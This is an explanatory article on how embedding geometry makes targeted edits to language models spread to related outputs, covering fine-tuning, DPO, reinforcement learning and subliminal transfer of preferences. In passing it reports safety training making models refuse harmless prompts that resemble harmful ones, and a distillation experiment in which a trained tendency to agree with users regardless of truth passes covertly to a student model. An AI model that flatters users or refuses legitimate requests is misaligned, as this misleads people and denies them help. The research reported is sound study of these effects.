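# How Embedding Geometry Spreads a Targeted Edit to Related Outputs

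## Embeddings, edits and what counts as a side effect

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. After the main training, developers often want to make a single correction, such as stopping the model from overusing a word, fixing a wrong fact, removing information about a topic, or making the model refuse a request. Correcting this target usually changes other outputs too. Many of them have numerical representations similar to the target's, including some of its synonyms and opposites.

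In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) compared 2,000 stories by Google's model gemma-3-12b with human writing and found the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often in the model's text. They then trained the model to avoid lists of such overused words and phrases, with 2,000 to 8,000 entries each. A standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), cut the listed patterns by 80 to 82 percent, but it also made the rest of the vocabulary less varied. A lexical diversity score, set at 100 for the original model, fell to 91, then 82, then 74 as the list grew. The missing words cannot explain that loss. The researchers' own method, which keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their old values, removed more of the listed patterns at every list length and held diversity between 95 and 101.

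A diversity score does not show which words disappeared. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) tracked individual words, but in an experiment that raised a word's probability instead of lowering it. Madl trained one model to imitate another that gave "seven" an inflated probability. The scores of other words rose roughly in line with their similarity to "seven" in the model's output layer (a rank correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match), and "eight", "nine" and "six" were among those that rose most.

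### From token to probability

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Catatonic", for example, may consist of the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Paech and colleagues point out that banning the word by its first token also blocks every other word that begins with the token "cat". Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers. The model's layers transform these vectors in turn and mix in information from earlier in the text. At each position, the last layer outputs a vector called the hidden state, which the model uses to predict the next token.

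For that prediction the model stores one fixed output vector per token, its unembedding row. The inner product of this row with the hidden state (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up the results) is the token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With *h* for the hidden state and *w* for the rows, the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h}}$$

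Suppose vectors have only two entries, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the text "The soup is too" produces the hidden state (1, 1).

| Token | Unembedding row | Logit | Probability | After a bias of −2.5 on "hot" | After the hidden state moves to (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (2, 1) | 3 | 66.5% | 14.0% | 30.7% |
| cold | (2, 0) | 2 | 24.5% | 62.9% | 18.6% |
| Tuesday | (−1, 2) | 1 | 9.0% | 23.1% | 50.6% |

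Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. For "hot" and "cold", the inner product is 4 and the lengths are √5 and 2, so the cosine is 0.89. For "hot" and "Tuesday", the inner product is 0, so the two rows are perpendicular.

Both edits in the table lower the logit of "hot" from 3 to 0.5, but they do it at different points. Logit bias is a setting in OpenAI's API that adds a number between −100 and 100 to one token's logit. The other logits stay the same, and the remaining tokens share the probability that "hot" loses, so "cold" becomes more likely. In OpenAI's example, a sentence about making soup might continue with "saucepan" when "pot" has a bias of −100.

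Training acts further back, on the weights, the adjustable numbers that produce the hidden state. The last column is a simplified picture of this. The hidden state has moved away from "hot" by half the length of that token's row. The logit of "cold" drops from 2 to 0, almost as far as that of "hot", because the two rows overlap. The logit of "Tuesday" stays at 1, and "Tuesday" becomes the likeliest word. (Real training also changes the rows themselves, and would normally reward some sensible replacement.)

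### Why opposites lie close together

The table gave "hot" and "cold" similar rows by assumption, but in a real model, training puts them near each other. Each time the model predicts a token, a small correction moves the correct next token's row toward the current hidden state and moves the other rows away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave each of those tokens. Two words that follow the same contexts therefore receive similar corrections. The effect also applies to hidden states. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) reports that contexts likely to continue with the same words had closely aligned vectors.

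In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) showed that this process aligns word vectors with the main components of a matrix recording which words ever follow which contexts. Their toy data consisted of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by a plant or an animal. The strongest component separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals, though the data contained no labels for these groups. The derivation assumes that every hidden state can vary freely and that there are at least as many dimensions as words. Large models have far fewer dimensions than words, so the derivation explains a tendency rather than the exact vectors of any real model. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) also supports this tendency by showing that if a model predicts well, the distance between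 the vectors of two frequent tokens reflects how much their contexts differ.

The contexts in which words appear are a poor guide to whether they are opposites, because people can call nearly anything either expensive or cheap. Researchers knew the consequences well before today's models from word vectors such as GloVe, which are built from counts of which words occur together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbors of three words in GloVe before and after a repair to the vectors.

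| Word | Neighbors in GloVe | Neighbors after counter-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

A restaurant-booking system that treated "cheaper" as another way of saying "expensive" would send its users to the wrong restaurants. To avoid such errors, counter-fitting pushes the vectors of listed antonyms apart until they are at least perpendicular, pulls listed synonyms together, and penalizes any growth in the distance between a word and its old neighbors. For the GloVe vectors, agreement with human similarity ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. The method also had a welcome effect on word pairs outside its lists. In a second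 set of vectors, it corrected eight badly misjudged pairs, five of which appeared in neither list.

Current models still have part of this problem. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) ran 1,000 word pairs for each of several relations through Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Cosine similarity between hidden states barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms, and in the middle layers almost all hidden states looked nearly identical by this measure. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, recognized antonym pairs in Llama with a peak accuracy of 0.98, against 0.74 for synonyms. The hidden states therefore encode opposition in particular directions, which overall cosine similarity obscures. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses such directions. The step from "bad" to "good" points in much the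 same direction as the step from "awful" to "great".

Some of the near-identity may be an artifact. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging hidden states over all tokens gives a cosine of about 1.0 for practically any two words, even random pairs, because one early token has enormous values that dominate the average. Diera and Scherp averaged over all tokens for their probes. If they also did so for their cosines, the cosines understate the real differences. This problem is less likely to affect the probe result because they rescaled every feature first, which removes a constant contribution like this one.

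Token directions also overlap because there are too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular. A space with *d* dimensions holds only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions for more than 128,000 tokens (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, 2025). Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions and accepting that their directions overlap. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the output rows of four open model families and found that the average squared cosine falls roughly as 1/*d*. For 4,096 dimensions, that makes a typical cosine about 0.016, which is small and unrelated to meaning. Larger overlaps come from usage. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), features that tend to occur together form clusters instead of spreading out.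 *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls these two kinds of overlap incidental and structural interference, respectively, and the structural kind is the greater risk for a developer who edits one word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for the features inside a model, as opposed to the rows of its output matrix.

### Four kinds of edit

Direct weight editing calculates a change to a few chosen weight matrices so that a given prompt yields a new answer. The edit usually targets a single fact, but it also affects other prompts to the degree that their internal vectors overlap with that of the edited prompt.

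Supervised fine-tuning continues ordinary training on a small set of examples of the output the developer wants. Each step adjusts all the trainable weights, and nothing in the procedure limits the effect to prompts like those in the examples.

Preference training works with comparisons. In one pair that Paech and colleagues used, a story opens with "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected next token is "Elara", and the accepted ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". DPO learns from such pairs directly, while reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces creature metaphors to a reward of this kind.

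Developers use unlearning to try to remove knowledge from a model. They supply a forget set of material to remove and usually a retain set of material to keep. They then train the model to perform worse on the forget set while trying to preserve its performance on the retain set.

### What an edit should change and what it should leave alone

The literature on fact editing has the most explicit tests of success. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists three: reliability, generalization and specificity. In an example from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), an edit is meant to make a model answer "Claudia Sheinbaum" to the question "Who is the president of Mexico?" Reliability measures whether the edited model gives that answer. Generalization measures whether it also does so when the question is reworded, for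 instance as "Who leads Mexico?" Specificity, which many papers call locality, measures whether unrelated questions still get their old answers. It is the share of test questions *x* for which *f\**(*x*) = *f*(*x*), where *f* is the original model and *f\** the edited one.

The formula uses the old model as the standard, so an old mistake that survives the edit counts as a success. It also compares only top answers, so the probability of a wrong answer could rise from 5 to 45 percent without changing the score.

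To tell whether a changed answer is a side effect, one has to know what follows from the edit. *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for fact edits, includes questions that share one part with the edited fact. In the Mexican case, these might ask for the capital of Mexico (same subject), the president of Colombia (same relation) or Sheinbaum's birthplace (same object). All three answers should stay the same. But the name of the Mexican president's spouse should change, because it follows from the new fact. Editing researchers call changes in related knowledge ripple effects, whether wanted or unwanted, while spillover refers only to the unwanted ones.

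An edit to the answer for "Who is the president of Mexico?" also changes the answer to "Who leads Mexico?" because the two questions have similar hidden states. But the hidden state for "Who is the president of Colombia?" is also close to the original, and that question shares more words with the original than the paraphrase does. If a question whose answer should stay the same is closer to the original than some paraphrase is, no distance cutoff can include the paraphrase and exclude that question. Widening the edit then improves generalization but reduces specificity, and narrowing it does the reverse.

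### Three kinds of closeness

"Close" can refer to output vectors, hidden states or gradients. When two tokens have close output vectors, their logits move together as the hidden state shifts, as with "hot" and "cold" above. This closeness is fixed in the model and doesn't depend on the text. Hidden states can be close for two prompts or for two positions in a text, and how close they are varies from layer to layer. Closeness between hidden states matters most when an edit changes a weight matrix, because a change that redirects one hidden state also redirects others that overlap with it.

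The gradient of a training example is a vector that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the example's error would grow if that weight increased. A training step moves the weights against the gradient, so a small step on one example also reduces the error on another if their gradients have a positive inner product, and increases it if the inner product is negative. This inner product is the most directly related to training of the three measures, but it takes more computation and changes as the weights change.

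The measures can disagree even in the soup example. One training example continues "The soup is too" with "hot" and another continues it with "cold". The hidden states are identical, and the output vectors for the two words have a cosine of 0.89. But the gradients of the two examples point partly in opposite directions, for both the output rows and the hidden state, because raising one word's logit lowers the other's probability.

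Evidence for one kind of closeness is therefore weak evidence for another. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) makes this point about claims that two tokens are "linked" inside a model. In a clear example from Madl, replacing the imitating model with a separately trained sibling cut a measure of gradient alignment from 0.29 to 0.07, but the chosen token's inflated probability still transferred in full. The sibling's output vectors had largely the same neighbors.

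## How training on one example changes the model's other answers

To a first approximation, the overlap between two examples' gradients determines how much a training step on one changes the model's answer to the other. Ren and Sutherland (2024) express this as a formula in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and use it to explain several side effects of fine-tuning, such as why training against a bad answer also makes most good answers less likely.

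### One training step, seen from another prompt

Suppose a developer trains a model to continue the prompt *x* with the token *y*. With *L* for the error (minus the log probability of *y*), ∇*L* for its gradient and η for a small step size, the training step changes the weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x, y)$$

The new weights also change the logits at any other prompt *x′*, and the softmax turns those logits into new probabilities. Chaining these dependencies gives the change in the log probability of every token at *x′*:

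$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. *G* is the error signal at the trained prompt. It has one entry per token, equal to the token's current probability, except that the entry for *y* is its probability minus 1. If the model gives *y* a probability of 0.1, the entry for *y* is −0.9, which the minus sign in the formula turns into an upward push. Every other token gets a downward push equal to its probability. As the model learns the example, *G* shrinks toward zero.

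*K* is the kernel, a table of inner products between logit gradients. Each entry pairs one token's logit at *x′* with one token's logit at *x* and measures how far the first moves when training pushes on the second. If their gradients are perpendicular, the push doesn't move the first logit.

*A* accounts for the softmax. Raising all logits by the same amount changes no probabilities, so *A* subtracts the average change, weighted by the probabilities at *x′*, from each logit's change. Ren (2025) calls the three factors prediction gap, similarity and normalization in a later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*.

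The formula doesn't include the correct answer for *x′*. The push comes entirely from *x*, and the kernel transmits it whether or not it improves the answer to *x′*. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 raises the probability of "4" for other 4s, but also for 9s that look similar. Over many epochs (passes through the training data), the network came to give extra probability to "9" for images of 4s.

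### When only the output matrix changes

The formula becomes much simpler if training leaves the hidden states alone and changes only the output matrix, whose rows are the unembedding rows. Each row then moves along the hidden state *h*(*x*) of the trained prompt, and the logits at the other prompt change by

$$\Delta z(x') = \eta \, \big(e_y - p(x)\big) \, \langle h(x), h(x') \rangle$$

Here *e<sub>y</sub>* is the one-hot target vector, with 1 for the desired token and 0 for all others. The kernel reduces to a single number, the inner product of the two hidden states. In the following example, the hidden states have length 1, the step size is 1, and on the trained prompt the model gives the target token a probability of 0.1 and another token 0.6.

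| Prompt | Overlap with the trained prompt | Target's logit | Rival's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 1 | +0.90 | −0.60 |
| Similar prompt | 0.8 | +0.72 | −0.48 |
| Perpendicular prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival happens to be the right answer at the similar prompt, the step has done damage there twice over. (Real steps are far smaller, but training takes many of them.)

In real models, the hidden states of different prompts are rarely perpendicular. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) reports an average cosine between hidden states from different samples of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. With a cosine of 0.61, the target's logit in the example would rise by 0.55 at an unrelated prompt, so an edit to the output matrix alone is poorly targeted.

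Training normally changes the earlier layers too, which adds a second part to the kernel. This part depends on how the hidden states change with the weights. It also contains the output matrix, so training that changes one token's score can change the scores of tokens with similar rows. Much of the improvement from training seems to come from this second part. When Tomihari trained only the output matrix, the model's reward hardly improved, and most of the gain came after training resumed on all the weights.

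The two parts are related. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved that if training freezes everything after a certain layer, a weighted inner product of the hidden states at that layer sets an upper limit on the size of the kernel, apart from a small error. The proof assumes that gradients depend almost linearly on those hidden states. Under that condition, pushing two prompts' hidden states apart also limits how much training on one can affect the other.

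### Fine-tuning and the answers it never included

To test the formula on language models, Ren and Sutherland drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Each example had a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they prepared responses that the model did not train on, such as rephrasings by ChatGPT, answers to other questions, random English sentences and the preferred response with its words shuffled. They measured the log probability of each kind of response after every 25 updates.

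Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised their log probability throughout training. The log probabilities of rephrasings, rejected responses and even random sentences rose slightly at first and then fell. The formula accounts for both phases. At first, the kernel transfers some of the increase to any text that resembles the training text, even if the only resemblance is that both are ordinary English. As the error signal shrinks, this effect shrinks too, and the similar responses lose probability because all probabilities must add up to 1. Shuffled words, which resemble the training text least, fell from the start.

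As training continued, the model also became more likely to answer one training question with the preferred response to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain some of the false statements that models make after fine-tuning. They measured the shift in probability, but not how often it produced a false answer.

The kernel also did not closely match similarity in meaning. Training on one response written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, regardless of their content. It raised them more than it raised the original dataset response that the training text paraphrased. During fine-tuning, rephrasings that kept the format but changed the meaning usually had higher probabilities than those that kept the meaning but changed the format. A developer who checks for side effects only among answers with a similar meaning would miss these changes.

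### The squeezing effect

Preference training and reinforcement learning also lower the probability of some answers. When a training step lowers the probability of an unlikely answer, most of the lost probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, and the other answers often lose probability too. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. A logit bias, by contrast, shares the lost probability among all the remaining answers.

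Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent to answers A, B and C, and training again changes only the output matrix, with a step size of 1 and a hidden state of length 1.

| Answer | Before | After a step against C | After a bias of −0.95 on C | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 81% | 72% | 58% |
| B | 25% | 18% | 26% | 36% |
| C | 5% | 1% | 2% | 6% |

The step against C reverses the signs of the earlier example. C's logit falls by 0.95, while the logits of A and B rise by their own probabilities, 0.70 and 0.25. Because A's logit rises so much more than B's, B loses probability even though the training signal didn't target it. A gains 11 percentage points, of which 4 come from C and 7 from B.

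For small steps, the formula implies that an answer other than the penalized one gains probability only when its probability plus the penalized answer's exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.555 in the example. When the step is against C, the total for B is only 0.30, so B loses probability. B and C both gain when the step is against A, because their totals are well above 0.555. Squeezing is therefore worst when the model strongly favors one answer and the penalized answer is already rare.

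For this simplified case, Ren and Sutherland proved that the probability of the penalized answer always falls and that the probability of the most likely other answer always rises. They also simulated a classifier with 50 classes. When all classes started near 2 percent, the probability removed from the penalized class was spread evenly over the rest. When the model favored a handful of classes and the training step penalized a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class's probability rose sharply, and even the other favored classes lost probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced the effect in a similar classifier without any neural network, so the softmax is enough to cause it.

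Standard DPO is prone to squeezing because its rejected responses come from a fixed dataset, and the model may already assign them low probability. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, almost every response they tracked lost probability, including the preferred ones. To find where the probability went, they summed the log probabilities of the model's top-ranked token at each position of the preferred response. That sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, a larger gain than supervised fine-tuning had produced for the preferred responses themselves (−130 to −90). Other responses also fell faster when the model had received more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, as expected if a more lopsided distribution makes squeezing worse.

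The best evidence that squeezing does harm is an experiment that tried to prevent it. Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen1.5-1.8B model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that DPO would no longer be lowering the probability of text that was already unlikely. After this fine-tuning, two judge models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, preferred its answers to a normally trained model's only 47 percent of the time. After four epochs of DPO, they preferred its answers 69 and 60 percent of the time, respectively. The top-ranked tokens also gained less probability during DPO than in the normal procedure. But the extra fine-tuning also doubled the number of responses the model learned from, so weaker squeezing may not be the only reason for the improvement.

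### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model usually trains on answers it has just generated. These tend to be fairly likely, which should reduce squeezing, but they bring out another effect of the kernel. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each question, rewards those that score above the group's average and penalizes the rest. They generated eight answers per math question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and made a single update for each, resetting the model between questions. The updates barely raised the probability of some correct answers and lowered that of others. Without the penalties, many of the weakest gains were several times larger.

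Many of the wrong answers that caused this were nearly right. In one, the model listed the primes below 30 correctly but then left out 29 when counting the odd ones, and got eight instead of nine. GRPO penalizes every token of such an answer equally, including the correct steps. The hidden states at those steps resemble those in the correct answers, so the penalty also affects the correct answers. Deng and colleagues derived a score for this effect from the inner products of the hidden states. For one model, the ten questions with the highest scores included six of the ten whose correct answers gained least. A random ranking would have put about two of them in the top ten.

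Removing all penalties lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five math benchmarks from 41.1 to 39.8 percent. Lifting the penalty only from the tokens with the most harmful overlap raised the probability of correct answers more than lifting it from the same number of random tokens. In full training runs, reducing the penalty on such tokens raised the model's average to 41.9 percent, and that of Qwen2.5-3B from 33.9 to 36.3 percent. The gains are modest, but the comparison with random tokens suggests that the overlap score identifies the tokens that cause the damage.

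Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, blame squeezing for the loss of variety that often accompanies reinforcement learning. They trained a model on up to 10,000 math questions and checked how many competition problems it could solve in at least one of 128 attempts. The number did not rise steadily with training. They then alternated GRPO with a phase that trained the model on a selection of its own answers, favoring unlikely ones. On one benchmark, this raised the share of problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved within 128 attempts from 53 to 63 percent.

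Squeezing is only one possible cause of the narrowing. According to *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), a penalty on an error's probability raises each alternative's logit in proportion to how likely that alternative already is, but the whole update also scales with the error's probability. Unlike a penalty on the log probability, it therefore fades as the error becomes rare. Rewards can also narrow the output. Tomihari showed that when hidden states overlap, the output-matrix part of a rewarded update also favors the sampled token over all others at every other prompt. After one epoch of training, the average entropy of a response's first token (a measure of how evenly the probability is spread) was 1.5 with high-reward data and 2.4 with low-reward data. This suggests that rewarded answers are a major source of the narrowing.

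### Where the formula stops working

The formula is a first-order approximation: it treats the effect of a step as proportional to the step's size. The error grows roughly with the square of the step size. The step against C in the table is already too large for the formula to be accurate. It predicts probabilities of 85, 19 and 1 percent, which add up to more than 100. It gets the direction right for all three answers but exaggerates A's gain. Actual fine-tuning uses much smaller steps, so the error of each one is usually negligible. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas common optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight.

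Over many steps, the bigger problem is that the kernel changes. Ren and Sutherland assume only that training on one example keeps affecting the same others most. In the digit network, where they could calculate the kernel directly, its size changed considerably, but the ranking of the digits stayed fairly stable after the early epochs. The full calculation took too much computation for language models, so they tracked a lower bound, which also stayed fairly stable. Lu and colleagues approximated the kernel for the first token of a response. It stayed high between harmful prompts and similar-sounding harmless ones throughout safety training, which they think is why models also refuse the harmless ones.

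That stability can break down in long reinforcement learning runs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. As the models got better at searching, more of their wrong answers began with a good search. By step 140, about 60 percent of the wrong answers started with a query that found the same documents as a correct answer's query, so training increasingly penalized behavior that right and wrong answers shared. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of the correct answers for more than half of the sampled questions, and training then collapsed. A kernel measured at the start of such a run would not have shown how much the right and wrong answers would later overlap.

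## How changing one word's probability moves related words

The kernel describes how training on one prompt changes the answers to another. At a single prompt the geometry is simpler, because all tokens share one hidden state. If an edit moves that hidden state by a vector *d*, the logit of each token *i* changes by the inner product of its unembedding row with *d*:

$$\Delta z_i = w_i \cdot d$$

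A logit stays the same only if its row is perpendicular to the move. The shortest move that raises a target's logit points along the target's row. If all rows have the same length, this move changes every other logit by the target's increase times the cosine between the two rows. A token whose row has a cosine of 0.9 with the target's row gets 90 percent of the increase, whether the token is a synonym, an opposite or a misspelling of the target.

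### Four words in two dimensions

Suppose the vectors have two entries and the model gives each of four words a probability of 25 percent. The table compares three moves that all raise the logit of "happy" by 2. Each cell shows the change in logit and the new probability.

| Word | Row | Shortest move (2, 0) | Direction of a training step (2, −0.85) | Holding "glad" fixed (2, −4.09) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
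| happy | (1, 0) | +2.0, 41.6% | +2.0, 39.9% | +2.0, 7.7% |
| glad | (0.9, 0.44) | +1.8, 34.1% | +1.4, 22.4% | 0, 1.0% |
| sad | (0.6, −0.8) | +1.2, 18.7% | +1.9, 35.4% | +4.5, 91.2% |
| seven | (0, 1) | 0, 5.6% | −0.9, 2.3% | −4.1, under 0.1% |

The shortest move that raises the logit of "happy" by 2 also raises the logit of "glad" by 1.8 and that of "sad" by 1.2. "Sad" still becomes less likely, because the logits of "happy" and "glad" rise more. Reversing the move lowers the logit of "happy" by 2, "glad" by 1.8 and "sad" by 1.2.

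If "glad" must also keep its logit, only one move in two dimensions meets both conditions. Its first entry must be 2 to raise "happy", and its second must be −4.09 to cancel the 1.8 that "glad" would otherwise gain. This move also raises the logit of "sad" by about 4.5 and lowers that of "seven" by about 4.1. The logits of "happy" and "glad" are then what the developer wanted, but the probability of "happy" falls from 25 to 7.7 percent because "sad" now has nearly all the probability.

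The closer two words' rows are, the further the hidden state must move to raise one word's logit while holding the other's fixed. For rows of length 1 with cosine *c*, this move is 1/√(1 − *c*²) times as long as the shortest one that raises the first logit by the same amount. The factor is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99, and a longer move generally disturbs the remaining tokens more.

Ordinary training doesn't take the shortest route either. A training step on "happy" moves the hidden state toward that word's row and away from the probability-weighted average of all the rows. The table shows a much larger step than a real one, to make comparison easier. In the table, "sad" gains more than "glad", although its row is farther from "happy", because the step also moves the hidden state away from "seven", and the row of "sad" points partly the opposite way from "seven". Which words move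 therefore depends on the words that training pushes down as well as on closeness to the target.

### The softmax bottleneck

Each extra dimension lets a developer hold one more word fixed. In Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, a single move could change the logits of 4,096 tokens by any amounts the developer chose, provided that none of those tokens' rows is a weighted sum of the others. Those changes would then determine the changes for the remaining 124,000 or so tokens.

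Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) described the same limit for whole models in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. A model's logits form a table with one row for each context and one column for each token. This table is the product of the hidden states and the output matrix, so its rank (the number of independent directions among its rows) cannot exceed the number of dimensions *d*. They proved that if the table of true log probabilities has a rank above *d* + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however it computes its hidden states.

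The claim that real language has such a high rank is a hypothesis. Yang and colleagues supported it by arguing that the next word depends heavily on context. For example, "korea" often follows "north" in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They also built a model that avoids the limit by averaging several softmax distributions. On the Penn Treebank, a standard set of news text, it lowered the best perplexity from 51.1 to 47.7. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which fits the best possible table of limited rank to word counts from real text. The paper doesn't settle whether a low-rank table still fits as the number of contexts grows.

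The bottleneck affects training as well as the final probabilities. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), it severely distorts the gradients that flow back through the output matrix. The error signal has an entry for every token, but it reaches the hidden state as a vector with only *d* entries. A signal to raise one word's probability and leave the others unchanged therefore loses much of its detail.

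The rank limit means that the embedding rows cannot all be independent, but it doesn't require "happy" and "glad" to have similar rows. A model could satisfy the limit by spreading small overlaps evenly over the whole vocabulary. At the typical cosine of 0.016, a token would receive less than 2 percent of a target's increase, far less than words that share contexts receive.

### A preference that returns through a word's neighbors

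The experiment with "seven" described earlier was one of several in which Madl tested whether a word's neighbors alone can pass on a preference for it. The main experiments used copies of two small pretrained models, Pythia-410M and Qwen3.5-0.8B. Madl fine-tuned one copy, the teacher, to favor one word, then trained another, the student, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on prompts of random tokens. Madl left the chosen word out of both the teacher's and the student's probabilities when comparing them, so the training signal didn't directly reward the student for predicting it.

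On neutral prompts the student had not seen in training, the word's probability still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen. Freezing the output matrix made no difference, so moving the hidden state was enough to raise the probability.

Madl calls the rank correlation of 0.44 between the other tokens' gains and their similarity to the target suggestive rather than decisive. A single direction in the hidden state predicts the gains far better. Its inner products with the output rows account for 99.5 percent of the variation in how much the tokens' logits rose. The formula for Δ*z* predicts such a close fit as long as the rows barely change. It doesn't predict the direction, which here was not simply the target's own row. In the table, the training step also points in a different direction from the row of "happy", so closeness to "happy" is an imperfect guide to the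 other words' gains.

To test for cause and effect, Madl edited the target's output row after training. The edit subtracts the part of the row that lies along its closest neighbors' rows, leaving a row perpendicular to all of them. Making "happy" perpendicular to "glad" would turn (1, 0) into about (0.19, −0.39), and moving the hidden state along "glad" would no longer change the score of "happy".

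In Pythia, this edit cut the word's probability from about 0.5 to less than 0.001. A student that had trained on the word directly still gave it a probability of 0.93 after the same edit, and perplexity on neutral text stayed at 24.4. As a control, Madl made the row perpendicular to an equal number of random directions, which had no effect. The results held for five separately trained teachers and eight target words, and for one word in Pythia-6.9B, a model 17 times as large.

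As Madl acknowledges, the edit also shortens the row (from 1 to 0.44 for "happy"), which tends to produce smaller logits. The word might have lost its probability for that reason, rather than because the overlap was gone. The random control doesn't rule this out, since random directions usually remove much less of a row than its closest neighbors do.

Madl therefore ran further tests that did not change the row. In one, training also ignored some of the target's closest neighbors or, for comparison, the same number of random tokens that are about as common.

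| Other tokens left out of training | Target's probability, leaving out neighbors | Target's probability, leaving out random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

These figures come from a single run, but the contrast is large. The effect is also widespread. Excluding the five closest neighbors still left two-thirds of it, so a developer who excluded only the obvious synonyms would have missed most of it.

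The reverse experiment used no specially trained teacher. Madl trained a student to give the target's neighbors an extra 0.2 or 0.4 of probability in total, again leaving out the target. The target's probability rose to 0.07 with the smaller increase and 0.13 with the larger. When random tokens received the extra probability instead, the target's stayed below about 0.0002. Extra probability on the neighbors is enough to raise the target's probability, though not to the 0.5 reached in the main experiment.

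The student never trained on the target, so the target's row did not influence its hidden states. Madl could therefore replace the row after training and see what the same student would have done with a different one. Rows that did not overlap with the neighbors gave the target no extra probability. Across 27 rows, the target's logit tended to rise more when its row was closer to the average of its neighbors (a rank correlation of 0.73). At the highest overlaps, the target's probability stopped rising because it was competing with neighbors that had risen just as much.

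### How far the result extends

The random-token prompts probably exaggerate the effect. When Madl trained the student on ordinary text with the target word deleted, the word's probability rose by 0.15, compared with 0.49 on random tokens. The average probability of ten single-token brand names rose to 0.40. When a name had several tokens, only the first token became more likely, and the model was no better at completing the name.

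In the Pythia family, the effect grew with model size, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. If a shortage of dimensions were the main cause, the effect should have shrunk as hidden states got wider relative to the vocabulary. Gemma-3-270M, the model with the fewest dimensions relative to its vocabulary, had the weakest effect, with a target probability of 0.00056. Larger models are also more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width. But the results suggest that overlap between words with similar uses matters more here than a shortage of dimensions.

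Madl found signs of the same pattern in a released model. Compared with its base version, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct gives much higher probabilities to words such as "always", "often", "typically" and "avoid". Making these words' rows perpendicular to neighboring rows removed nearly all of the increase, but making them perpendicular to random directions did not. The same objection about shortened rows applies to this test, and Madl didn't repeat all the other controls on this model.

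Madl also tested a more complex habit by training a teacher based on Gemma-3-1B to agree with users' claims whether or not they were true. The student picked up 63 percent of this tendency, although its training ignored words of agreement and correction. Ignoring the neighbors of those words too lowered the figure only to 59 percent, whereas removing neighbors had nearly eliminated the preference for a single word. The habit must therefore have spread mostly through something other than these neighbors.

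### Subliminal learning and the owl in the numbers

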